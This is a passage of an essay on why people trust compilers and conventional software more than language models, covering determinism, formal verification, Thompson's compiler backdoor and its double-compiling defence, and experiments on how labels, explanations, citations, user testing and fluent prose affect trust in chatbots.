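In a Lobsters forum discussion of Keles's post, one programmer objected that determinism was what made it safe to accept a compiler's output without checking it. Another called determinism a red herring and said that people want control and understanding, which some random systems allow and some deterministic ones don't.

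Aaron Eline (2026) argues in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* that people trust a compiler partly because of the community that maintains it. Eline admits that all the major compilers have bugs, but when someone reports one, the maintainers can reliably find the fault in the source code, fix it and add a test so that it doesn't come back. Nobody can yet do this with a model's weights. Eline is describing both a property of the software and the habits of its maintainers, and a badly maintained compiler would have only the property.

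### A model that always repeats itself and is wrong one time in ten

To help separate these reasons, suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question, word for word, and one answer in ten is wrong. The wrong answers read just like the right ones.

Repeatability would be useful. A shop could ask the model its customers' 200 most common questions, have someone check the answers, and correct the 20 or so that were wrong. The other 180 or so would stay right for as long as the shop kept the same model. If a customer complained about an answer, the shop could reproduce it exactly.

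If a repeatable model gets one question in ten wrong, the user still has a one in ten chance of a wrong answer to a question that nobody has checked, and asking again doesn't help. A random model could be better in this respect. If it went wrong at random one time in ten on every question, a user could ask five times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. When the repeatable model is wrong, it would give the same wrong answer five times, which a user might easily mistake for confirmation. Real models fall in between, because they repeat only some of their mistakes.

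Repeatability also covers only the exact wording that someone checked, since a customer who rephrases a question gives the model a new input. If a task takes ten steps, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of error, the model completes them all correctly only about 35 per cent of the time.

Van Doren's random compiler produces different output on every run, but a programmer can look up in the specification what a new program will do. The maintainers can trace a wrong translation to a line of code, although randomness may make the error harder to reproduce, and the compiler has made very few errors over years of use. These reasons for trust don't depend on determinism, and the repeatable model lacks them. Its output is repeatable but wrong one time in ten.

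Van Doren goes too far, though, when he calls determinism completely irrelevant. Programmers routinely use it to reproduce faults and compare versions, and it makes it possible to defend against one kind of attack on compilers, described below.

### Exact notation and the people who check it

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Edsger Dijkstra (1979) argued that people who want to program in ordinary language have misunderstood where the difficulty lies. He accepted that a machine programmed this way would take over some of the programmer's work, but thought it could leave both programmer and machine with more to do, because they would also have to make sure they had understood each other. A formal notation has a few simple rules that exclude many kinds of nonsense people can hardly avoid in their native language. He wrote that the "naturalness" of ordinary language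 comes down to how easily people use it to make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to use as to build. Chatbots have turned out to be easy to use, at least at first, but his warning about hidden nonsense has proved more accurate. In an earlier note, he had criticised programming languages that imitate ordinary text, because a checker who knows the problem but not programming "will be misled by the familiarity of the characters and the words". He expected that such a checker would probably be satisfied once they recognised the problem. Someone who reads a chatbot's well-written answer about a subject they half know is in much the same position.

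Haldar, in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, agrees with Dijkstra about formal notation but thinks the argument applies mainly to software such as operating systems and compilers. For most applications, such as a social media feed, nobody can say in advance what "correct" means, and people find out by building a version and changing it. A payroll program also changes over time, but every payslip has a correct amount. *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026) quotes the software engineer Fred Brooks, who considered specification, design and testing the hard part of building software. That work remains when a model writes the code.

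Because programs are written in an exact notation, people or software can construct a logical proof that a program meets its specification, which is called formal verification. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, doubted that such proofs would give anyone much confidence. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining it to colleagues, sending it to referees, simplifying it and using it in other work, which brings mistakes to light, and not merely because a proof exists. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later.

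Program verifications get no such treatment, because they are long, dull and almost unreadable. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would know that the code matched its specification, but not whether it was safe or what it would do beyond its limits. They also point out that people's wishes are informal and programs are formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other, and no proof can cover that informal step. Keles's shop owner leaves this step to the model.

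Their article provoked strong replies. *Letter to the Editor* credits it with excellent observations but objects that it presented ignoring verification and believing in it naively as the only two options. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that people were still accusing the article of polemical overreach 40 years later. Events have also contradicted the article's prediction that verification was "bound to fail". As Eline mentions, the C compiler CompCert has a verified optimiser, and a testing tool that found many bugs in other C optimisers found none in CompCert's.

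Yet Eline also says that very few people use verified compilers. Most programmers rely on ordinary ones, which others have used, tested and repaired for decades, much as De Millo and colleagues described. Their article gives an example of programmers relying on something without understanding it, an algorithm called Reverse Cuthill-McKee. Programmers used it for years because it outperformed the original version in tests and in production, before anyone proved that it was better.

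### When the source code is clean and the program is not

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that reading a program's source code can't guarantee what the program will do. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, altered a C compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this change. But the compiler was itself written in C and translated its own source code, so Thompson added a second change that made it recognise that code and insert both changes. He compiled this version once, then deleted the changes from the source code. Every compiler later built from the clean source code still contained them.

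The altered compiler was deterministic, and it planted the secret password every time. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't create themselves. The article's subtitle suggests that "perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software". *Ken Thompson* (2016), a blog post about the lecture, mentions real attacks of this type through the programming tools Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015.

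Thompson's conclusion now looks a little too bleak, because there is a defence called diverse double-compiling. A checker translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler matches its source code, the final program should be identical to it, bit for bit. An attacker would have to plant the same trick in both compilers to escape notice. The comparison needs repeatable output, so it wouldn't work with Van Doren's random compiler. Here determinism does help justify trust, because it lets people check one program against another.

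### Trusting a system for its record

Even when source code accurately describes a program, nobody can follow every step the computer takes. If a processor performs a billion steps in one second, a person checking one step per second would need about 32 years to check them all. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person to know them all. By this standard, a weather simulation is opaque too, even though people wrote its code.

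In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that scientists can still have good reason to believe such results. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, while a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

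For a computer simulation, Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that the process is reliable:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that recur across different models
- a history of successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts, which they consider weak evidence by itself

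They also expect scientists to have reasons for thinking the tests are reliable, but admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán later extended this account to algorithms in general. On this view, a user could be justified in believing a language model without being able to inspect it. But an espresso machine makes the same few drinks every day, while people ask chatbots about everything from spelling to chest pain. Suppose a model is right 99 per cent of the time about spelling and 60 per cent of the time about drug doses. If nine questions in ten concern spelling and the rest concern doses, its overall accuracy is about 95 per cent, which would badly mislead someone asking about a dose. A record is useful only if it covers the kind of question being asked and the version of the model being used.

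A rare error can also be serious even if it hardly changes a system's success rate. A face-recognition system might nearly always identify the right suspect but accuse one innocent person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity the account uses, thinks one such error could be reason enough to stop calling the system reliable. Durán defends the account against this objection.

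Medicine has a similar dispute. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) acknowledges that the most powerful machine learning methods often sacrifice explanation for accuracy, but argues against putting explanation first. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is patchy, evidence that a method works can matter more than an explanation of how it works.

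The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued the opposite in the same year. For high-stakes decisions, she wanted people to use models they can interpret from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, and she disputed that this usually reduces accuracy. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar distinction by Babic, Cohen and colleagues. An interpretable system decides with a function that people can follow, while an "explainable" one still decides with a black box, whose results a simpler function approximates. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can help doctors use a system well.

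Whether an interpretable system is better than a more accurate black box depends largely on how much its explanations help people catch errors. Suppose a black box misdiagnoses 50 patients in 1,000, and an interpretable system misdiagnoses 70. If doctors who can follow the interpretable system's reasoning correct 30 of its errors without adding any, 40 remain and it is the better choice. If they correct only 10, 60 remain and the black box is better. Philosophical argument alone can't establish these numbers. In a 2025 review of the arguments, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

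Rudin's alternative suits a risk score calculated from a dozen measurements. But no fully interpretable system can yet answer free-form questions as well as a large language model, so people usually have to choose between relying on a chatbot's track record, checking its answers and not using it.

### If almost nobody inspects software

Very few people read the source code of the programs they use, and even fewer read the machine code. Most couldn't if they tried, so it seems odd to say that people trust software because they can inspect it.

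One reply is that it is enough for somebody to be able to inspect the program. Patients don't read the trial data for their medicines, but they benefit because regulators do. If a program has ten million users and one in 100,000 reads its code, it has 100 readers. Even if each has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing a certain fault, and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is above 99 per cent. Everyone else can then benefit from the repair. But if all 100 skip the check because they assume someone else has done it, the chance is zero.

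The reply also assumes that people who find a fault will report it. In the Post Office scandal, people with access to the Horizon accounting system knew of faults that those accused on its evidence couldn't see. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* includes the public among those who must assess whether a computer system is trustworthy, because an error can have serious moral and legal consequences. Most people can do this only indirectly, by asking who examined the system, what they were allowed to see and whether they would lose anything by reporting a fault.

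Language models make this dependence on experts harder to justify. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that existing accounts of how scientists rely on one another don't yet cover opaque AI systems. Someone who doubts a step in a colleague's program can ask the colleague to look it up and explain it. A language model's developer can report how often the model failed in tests, but usually can't say which step would make it fail on a particular question.

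## Experiments on labels, explanations and users' own tests

Most people who use a program or a chatbot never look inside it. They judge it by what they hear about it, what it shows them and what happens when they try it. Psychologists can vary these one at a time by giving two groups the same advice under different labels, adding an explanation or sources to the same answer, or letting people test a system and asking about their trust before and after.

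### The same advice under different names

In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) found that people consistently preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and were more likely to follow its advice. This held both for predicting share prices, which the researchers considered an objective task, and for measuring romantic attraction, which they considered subjective. In the first study, 115 people said whether they would rather have advice from a human or from a system given one of several names. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to one name and one task, then measured how far each person moved towards the system's recommendation (the "weight of advice").

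A consistent effect can still be small. Suppose someone expects a share to cost £80 next month and receives advice that it will cost £100. If they gave a chatbot's advice a weight of 0.3 and an algorithm's a weight of 0.4 (both figures are invented), they would revise their estimate to £86 after the chatbot's advice and £88 after the algorithm's. With hundreds of participants, researchers could reliably detect a difference like that, but it would change few people's decision to buy.

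In *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) had earlier compared ten terms for a system, including "computer program", "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". In their first study, 397 people rated the system's properties, for example how complex, controllable or human-like it sounded, and judged whether it or a person would be better at tasks such as medical diagnosis. The second study, with 622 people, reused short stories from a well-known experiment in which an algorithm assigns work, schedules shifts, hires people or evaluates them. The researchers changed only what the stories called the system. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it.

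Before the first study, Langer and colleagues had guessed that "computer program" would sound less complex than "artificial intelligence" and more familiar than "machine learning", since people use computer programs every day. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) found that people responded better to a system when it was described as more advanced. If people trust what they think they can understand, the simpler description should have done better. Participants used a simulated training system for job interviews, which gave feedback on how to answer questions. Those who had read that it used a more advanced AI model agreed more with its outputs, rated it more favourably and were more willing to use what it produced than those who had read that it used a basic one.

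Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, recommend a "learning" label to make people more willing to use algorithms, after five studies with 1,167 participants on financial and healthcare tasks. A system that learns is usually harder to inspect than one that follows fixed rules, and its earlier test results may no longer apply once it has changed. People may like the label because it suggests that the system will improve. Words such as "advanced" and "learning" seem to raise expectations of performance, so they can increase trust even when the system they describe is harder to check.

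Some labels have no measurable effect. In Zhang's *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects and revised their answers after seeing advice from a GPT model. Attributing the advice to an "AI chatbot" rather than a human "expert" made no significant difference to how much weight the students gave it. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues ran an experiment in which a chatbot informed 508 people about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Telling some of them that the chatbot's training data were uncertain didn't significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. These judgments depended most on people's existing attitudes.

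### What a label can show about real software

If two groups get identical advice under different labels and one follows it more, the label must be the cause. Nobody in the "algorithm" group had read any code or seen a better record of past answers, so Chacon and colleagues' result shows that people can favour an algorithm for reasons unrelated to inspecting it.

An experiment on labels doesn't show why people trust the software they already use. Someone who has used the same spreadsheet for ten years knows far more about it than its name. Langer and colleagues point out that people rely on whatever stands out when they know little else, and in many experiments on automated decisions the name was almost the only thing participants learned about the system. Label effects may well shrink once people have seen how a system performs.

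The labels "chatbot" and "algorithm" are also poor stand-ins for language models and inspectable software. "Chatbot" may remind people of a shop's help window that couldn't cancel an order, and "algorithm" may remind them of a calculator or of the system that chooses their next video, which few people can inspect. A language model also runs on an algorithm, so both labels could truthfully describe the same product.

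A direct test would give some people a real rule-based program and others a real language model, with both systems right and wrong on the same questions. Half of each group would be able to inspect how their system produced its answers. The researchers would also have to vary the format of the answers, because if the program displays "£54" and the model writes a friendly paragraph, any difference in trust could come from the paragraph. Each system would therefore need a version that answers in prose and a version that gives bare figures. Two systems, two formats and two levels of access make eight groups. A label study needs only two groups, but it can't separate these influences.

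### Explanations people can read

Explanations come closer to inspection than labels do, because they are at least meant to show something about the answer. According to Ding, Facciani and colleagues in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), some researchers found in early experiments that explanations increase trust, while others, including Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), found no significant effect. Ding and colleagues suspect that the results differ partly because trust was measured in different ways. Some researchers used questionnaires, and others, including Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, looked at what people did.

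Ahn, Almaatouq, Gulabani and Hosanagar ran two online experiments, with 800 and 711 people, which are described in Knowledge at Wharton. Participants predicted whether people who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw an AI model's prediction and could change their own. They earned more if they did well. Making the model interpretable, so that participants could see how it arrived at its predictions, had no significant effect on how much weight they gave its advice. Telling them afterwards whether the predictions had been right had a larger effect.

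Neither kind of information improved the participants' own predictions more than modestly, partly because people used the advice badly. Some distrusted the AI after a single failure. As an example of too much trust, the researchers describe a user who estimates the chance of a second date at 25 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 50 per cent and moves to 75 per cent. The weight of advice is then (75 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 2, so the user moved twice as far as the AI recommended.

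People may want an explanation mainly when something surprises them. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes an experiment with 227 single people on a dating site the researchers had invented. Participants read that the site normally found five "top picks", then saw two, five or ten. Those who got five trusted the site without needing to know how it worked. Those who got ten trusted it more if they received a short explanation, and those who got two needed a more detailed one.

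Each of the nine test conditions had only about 25 people, so the finer differences could easily be due to chance. But explanations increased trust even though the researchers had decided in advance how many picks each person would see, so no explanation could have revealed how the site had really found two matches or ten.

Explanations from a language model raise a similar problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use "explanation" to mean the supporting details that a chatbot normally gives with its answer. These details are reasons to think the answer is correct, but they needn't describe how the model arrived at it. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. The participants treated contradictions in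 a response as a warning and looked for sources to check the details.

In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from "Theta", a made-up language model. Kim and colleagues wrote its responses beforehand using ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, so that they could control what each response contained. A response could be right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Every participant saw a mixture.

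Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, so their benefit depends on how often the system is right. If explanations persuade people to accept ten more answers in every hundred, regardless of whether they are right, about nine of those ten will be right when the system is 90 per cent accurate, but only about four when it is 40 per cent accurate.

Sources worked better than explanations. They increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. But both sources and explanations made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Someone who feels surer because of a source therefore can't tell from that feeling whether they are better informed or just more comfortable.

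People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies than when it was consistent or when there was none. For example, a response might deny that Paris has hosted the Olympics more often than Tokyo, then list three Games in Paris and two in Tokyo. A reader who knows nothing about the Olympics can see that something is wrong. Kim and colleagues used inconsistencies that occurred naturally in the responses instead of adding them at random, so the inconsistent responses may have differed in other ways as well. The result still suggests that people read explanations to some extent, although they can't detect a wrong explanation this way if it is consistent.

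In other experiments, giving reasons made little difference. Zhang found that a written justification didn't significantly change how much weight students gave to advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) states its main result in its title. One possible reason is that people who will follow a chatbot anyway don't need persuading. More worryingly, Zhang also found no significant difference between the weight students gave to correct and incorrect advice. On this evidence, the students couldn't tell which advice to follow, with or without a justification.

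### Relevant and random citations

Ding and colleagues tested whether a citation has to be relevant to increase trust. In March 2024 they had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number after the answer that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search on the answer, while others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. With random addresses, an answer about the distance to the moon might have cited a page about sales software.

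Answers without a citation got an average rating of 7.73, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17. The difference between one and five citations wasn't significant. Answers to factual questions scored 0.37 points higher than other answers, so the kind of question mattered about as much as whether the answer had a citation.

Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, they estimate that a citation added 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and that this fell by 0.27 if the citation was random. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, and together they imply that a random citation added only about 0.13 points compared with no citation. They also treat each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which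 probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The evidence that relevant citations increase trust is stronger than the evidence that random ones do.

Participants moved the mouse over a citation in just under 10 per cent of the answers that had one (193 of 1,976). About two in five of the participants who were shown citations did so at least once. They were more likely to do so when there were five citations, but having five also makes it easier to touch one by accident. Moving the mouse over a citation showed only the page's address, which could reveal that the page was about sales software, for example, but not whether a relevant page supported the answer.

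When participants checked a citation, they tended to trust the answer less. The researchers describe this as a decrease in trust, but they didn't randomly assign who would check. Their own theory, taken from Baier, is that people monitor less when they trust more. Someone who already doubted an answer would then be more likely to check its source, and the low rating would come from the doubt. Answers whose random citations people had checked got an average rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. Finding a random citation didn't lower people's ratings of later answers either. If participants noticed that the source was irrelevant, it doesn't seem to have made them trust the chatbot less.

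This doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Ding and colleagues didn't record whether the answers were right, so they couldn't tell deserved trust from undeserved trust. Even a random citation can make answers look better on average, but only a relevant one can also contain information that helps some readers reject a wrong answer.

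### When users try to trip a chatbot up

People can also learn about a system by testing it themselves, but they can conclude less about other inputs from one good chatbot answer than from one passed test of a spreadsheet formula.

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to test a chatbot for problematic, questionable or unfair responses. They had 551 conversations with it through the researchers' tool and could flag anything that seemed wrong. They mostly chose topics from their everyday use and often failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards they considered the chatbot more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

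The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that many participants treated a session of trick questions as their own test of the chatbot and assumed it was reliable if it passed. They tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for something illegal. Tolsdorf and colleagues think much of the rise in trust came from surface cues, above all the chatbot's performance and usefulness, and from a tendency to treat its answers as deliberate and reasoned.

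Such an audit can establish little, because people had only about two conversations each. If somebody asked ten unrelated questions in that time and got ten good answers, the earlier formula for a run of tests without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent. A chatbot that goes wrong on a quarter of such questions would pass this audit more than one time in twenty.

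Bias is even harder to find this way. Suppose a chatbot recommends interviews for 60 per cent of job applicants with one kind of name and 50 per cent of equally qualified applicants with another. No single answer would look unfair. By the usual statistical standard, a tester would need nearly 400 applications of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, far more than anyone could try in two conversations.

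Trusting a chatbot more after such a test can still be reasonable. A sceptic who expects five bad answers out of ten and finds only one has learned that the chatbot is better than they thought, even though they found a fault. The researchers compared people's opinions before and after, and everyone did some testing, so the study can't separate the effect of testing from the effect of using a helpful chatbot for a while. The danger is that people will assume a good result on the things they tried also applies to things they didn't try. Confirming that a chatbot won't explain how to build a bomb, for example, doesn't show whether it treats job applicants fairly.

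### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Older experiments suggest that people are less forgiving of a machine that makes mistakes than of a person who does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model forecast outcomes such as students' performance were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the opposite tendency, which they called "algorithm appreciation". People relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, whether they were estimating quantities from a picture or predicting the popularity of songs or romantic attraction.

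The two results are fairly compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail and were comparing it with another person. Their appreciation weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Aversion is therefore more likely when people have seen the algorithm make a mistake or think they could do the task themselves, and appreciation is more likely when they have no record of its performance and the alternative is a stranger's opinion.

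Aversion may also wear off. Kausel, Reyes and Chacon, in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, gave people advice over several days. When the advice was inaccurate, people used it less if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human, but this penalty was strong at first and tended to fade. Aversion may not appear at all with written answers. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to economic questions, varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had produced the answers, and found no evidence of aversion.

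Rejecting an algorithm because of one visible error can lead to worse predictions. Knowledge at Wharton cites an analysis of 136 studies that compared algorithms' health predictions with those of clinicians. The algorithms did better in 64 studies, about equally well in 64 and worse in only eight.

Unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, the people who tested a chatbot for Tolsdorf and colleagues trusted it more even after finding a problem. The difference may lie in how the two kinds of system fail. Anyone who learns the outcome can see how far a forecast missed. A chatbot's mistake may go unnoticed, or the user may have to argue that it is a mistake, and it comes between other answers that seem helpful. If this is right, people lose trust in conventional forecasting software after errors partly because the errors are easy to recognise, and they would lose less trust in a language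 model that failed just as often.

### Whether inspection itself changes trust

These experiments give little support to the idea that ordinary users trust a system because they can inspect it. When Ahn and colleagues showed people how a model reached its predictions, they followed it no more than before. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the participants who got citations never checked one. The results people could see mattered more, in both the speed-dating experiments and the work on algorithm aversion.

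Appearing open to inspection seems to increase trust. The best evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, because the explanations they showed people made them accept more wrong answers, which a real check should have prevented. The random citations are weaker evidence, for the reasons above.

The effect of actually inspecting a system on trust is harder to determine, because none of these researchers randomly assigned people to inspect or not. To measure it, they could give everyone the same answers, require a random half of the participants to open a source and read the relevant passage before deciding, and give the other half an equally long unrelated task. If inspection works as it should, the first group would trust right answers more and wrong ones less, so its average trust might hardly change. A researcher who looked only at the average would then wrongly conclude that inspection had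 no effect.

Programmers might also give different results from the general public. Someone who can follow the eight lines of the shop's billing program gets more from seeing them than someone who can't, and the participants in these experiments mostly had no training to assess the systems they saw.

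## Experiments on fluent and confident language

People who don't look inside a chatbot have to judge its answers by what they can see, which is mostly prose. Readers might become more confident in an answer because of its fluency, its length, how quickly it appears, or a statement of confidence such as "I am certain" or "I think". Researchers can easily confuse these effects in an experiment. For example, a model asked to sound surer may also write more.

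### Why easy reading can feel like truth

Psychologists studied fluency long before chatbots existed. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz asked people whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. They printed some statements in colours that were easy to read against a white background and others in colours that were harder to read. People judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often, even though the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

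The usual explanation is that readers take the ease of reading a claim as a sign that it is true. The ease may come from clear print, a simple sentence or having come across the claim before, but readers don't notice the source. Since nothing feels wrong, they don't stop to check.

Later experiments support the second step well. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that people rated false statements, such as that the short pleated skirt worn by Scots is called a sari, as truer if they had read them before, even when they knew the right answer.

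People also seem to learn to associate easy reading with truth. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Christian Unkelbach trained people on statements that tended to be false when they were easy to read. Afterwards, they were more inclined to judge new easy-to-read statements false. A short training session shouldn't have been able to reverse an innate tendency, so the association looks more like a rule of thumb that people pick up because it usually works.

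The third step, that ease stops people from checking, has weaker support. *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) reported that people solved more trick problems, whose obvious answer is wrong, when the font was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them think more carefully. But *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. Making a text hard to read may therefore lower people's belief in it without helping them find its mistakes.

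To test the third step with chatbots, researchers have to record whether people check the answers, because a questionnaire about trust wouldn't show this. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026) review how people respond to chatbots' invented answers and point out that researchers often don't distinguish between scepticism, verification and reliance.

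### Fluency as evidence about the writer

Among people, fluency was a fair sign of knowledge, because it is hard to explain something clearly without understanding it. Suppose a stranger explains a clause in a lease, and the reader thinks it equally likely that the stranger does or doesn't know the law. Suppose also that 80 per cent of people who know the law would write a smooth explanation, and only 20 per cent of people who don't know it would manage to. (These figures are invented.) If the explanation is smooth, the chance that the stranger knows the law is

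(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The smoothness of the explanation has raised the reader's confidence from 50 to 80 per cent, and rightly so.

A language model writes smoothly nearly all the time. If half its answers are right, and 98 per cent of both the right and the wrong ones are smooth, the same calculation gives (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.5, so the reader can't use the style to judge whether an answer is right. A reader who still applies the old rule, and treats smooth writing as a sign of a right answer, will be 80 per cent confident in it.

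Training makes this imbalance likely because nearly every sentence in the training text gives the model practice at grammar and tone, while the rules on subletting in one town may appear only a handful of times. The model can therefore learn how a legal explanation sounds without learning the rule. In *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, Vidotto (2026) adds that later training rewards answers for being helpful and persuasive, and connects this to the "truth effect" that Reber and Schwarz studied. His essay reports no experiment, but it fits what developers say about how they train models.

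Fluency was never a perfect sign of knowledge in people either. A good lawyer writing in her third language may sound less knowledgeable than a fluent salesman who knows little about the subject. But readers had other ways to judge a person, such as asking about their training or what they stood to gain. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty for those strategies.

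Readers needn't distrust an answer because it is smooth. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time on common questions, they can reasonably believe most of what it writes about them because of that record, but the prose doesn't help them find the other 5 per cent. Unkelbach's participants could unlearn their rule of thumb because he told them which statements were false. Chatbot users seldom get that kind of feedback.

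### Changing the fluency and keeping the errors

To find out whether fluent prose hides errors, researchers need to show the same errors in fluent and clumsy prose to readers who could recognise them. For example, they could ask people who had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings* to judge chatbot conversations about the book. Some conversations would be fluent and others clumsy, and half of each kind would contain false statements.

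The quiz would be a sensible precaution, because someone who has never heard of Frodo will miss a mistake about him however it is worded, and the researchers would learn nothing about fluency from that reader. They would also need the conversations without errors, because readers might give the fluent conversations better marks whether or not they contain false statements. Those readers may simply like good writing, and could still be noticing every error. If fluency hides errors, readers should notice fewer false statements in the fluent conversations than in the clumsy ones.

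Professionals might be harder to mislead than fans of a novel, or they might be busier and more willing to delegate. In *Eclipsing Expertise*, Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026) describe an experiment in which a system gives experts advice based on the same analysis, including one deliberate logical error, and varies only the eloquence of the wording. They expect eloquent wording to make experts less vigilant, but their abstract lists "expected contributions" and no results, so it isn't evidence of that effect.

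Eloquent writing can also have low processing fluency, meaning that it is hard to take in. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) found that readers judged an author less intelligent when the text used needlessly long words. If the "eloquent" version of advice in an experiment is full of ornate phrases, experts may trust it less for that reason, and a null result wouldn't show that easy prose is harmless.

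The strongest evidence on fluency itself still comes from older studies of single statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile." Those findings may not apply to a page of legal advice, which gives the reader more chances to notice a contradiction but also more to be impressed by. There is better evidence on two other features of chatbot prose, stated confidence and length.

### Stated confidence and length

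A language model's probabilities contain information that its prose leaves out. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, "Sydney" had a probability of only 0.26, but if the software drew that word, the sentence would look just as certain. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches readers.

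Two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers with their ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They couldn't see the models' probabilities.

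The researchers scored both sets of estimates in two ways. The first, calibration error, measures how far confidence is from the actual success rate. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent confident in 60 answers, of which 55 per cent are right, and 50 per cent confident in another 40, of which 45 per cent are right. The calibration error is

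0.6 × |0.90 − 0.55| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.45| = 0.23

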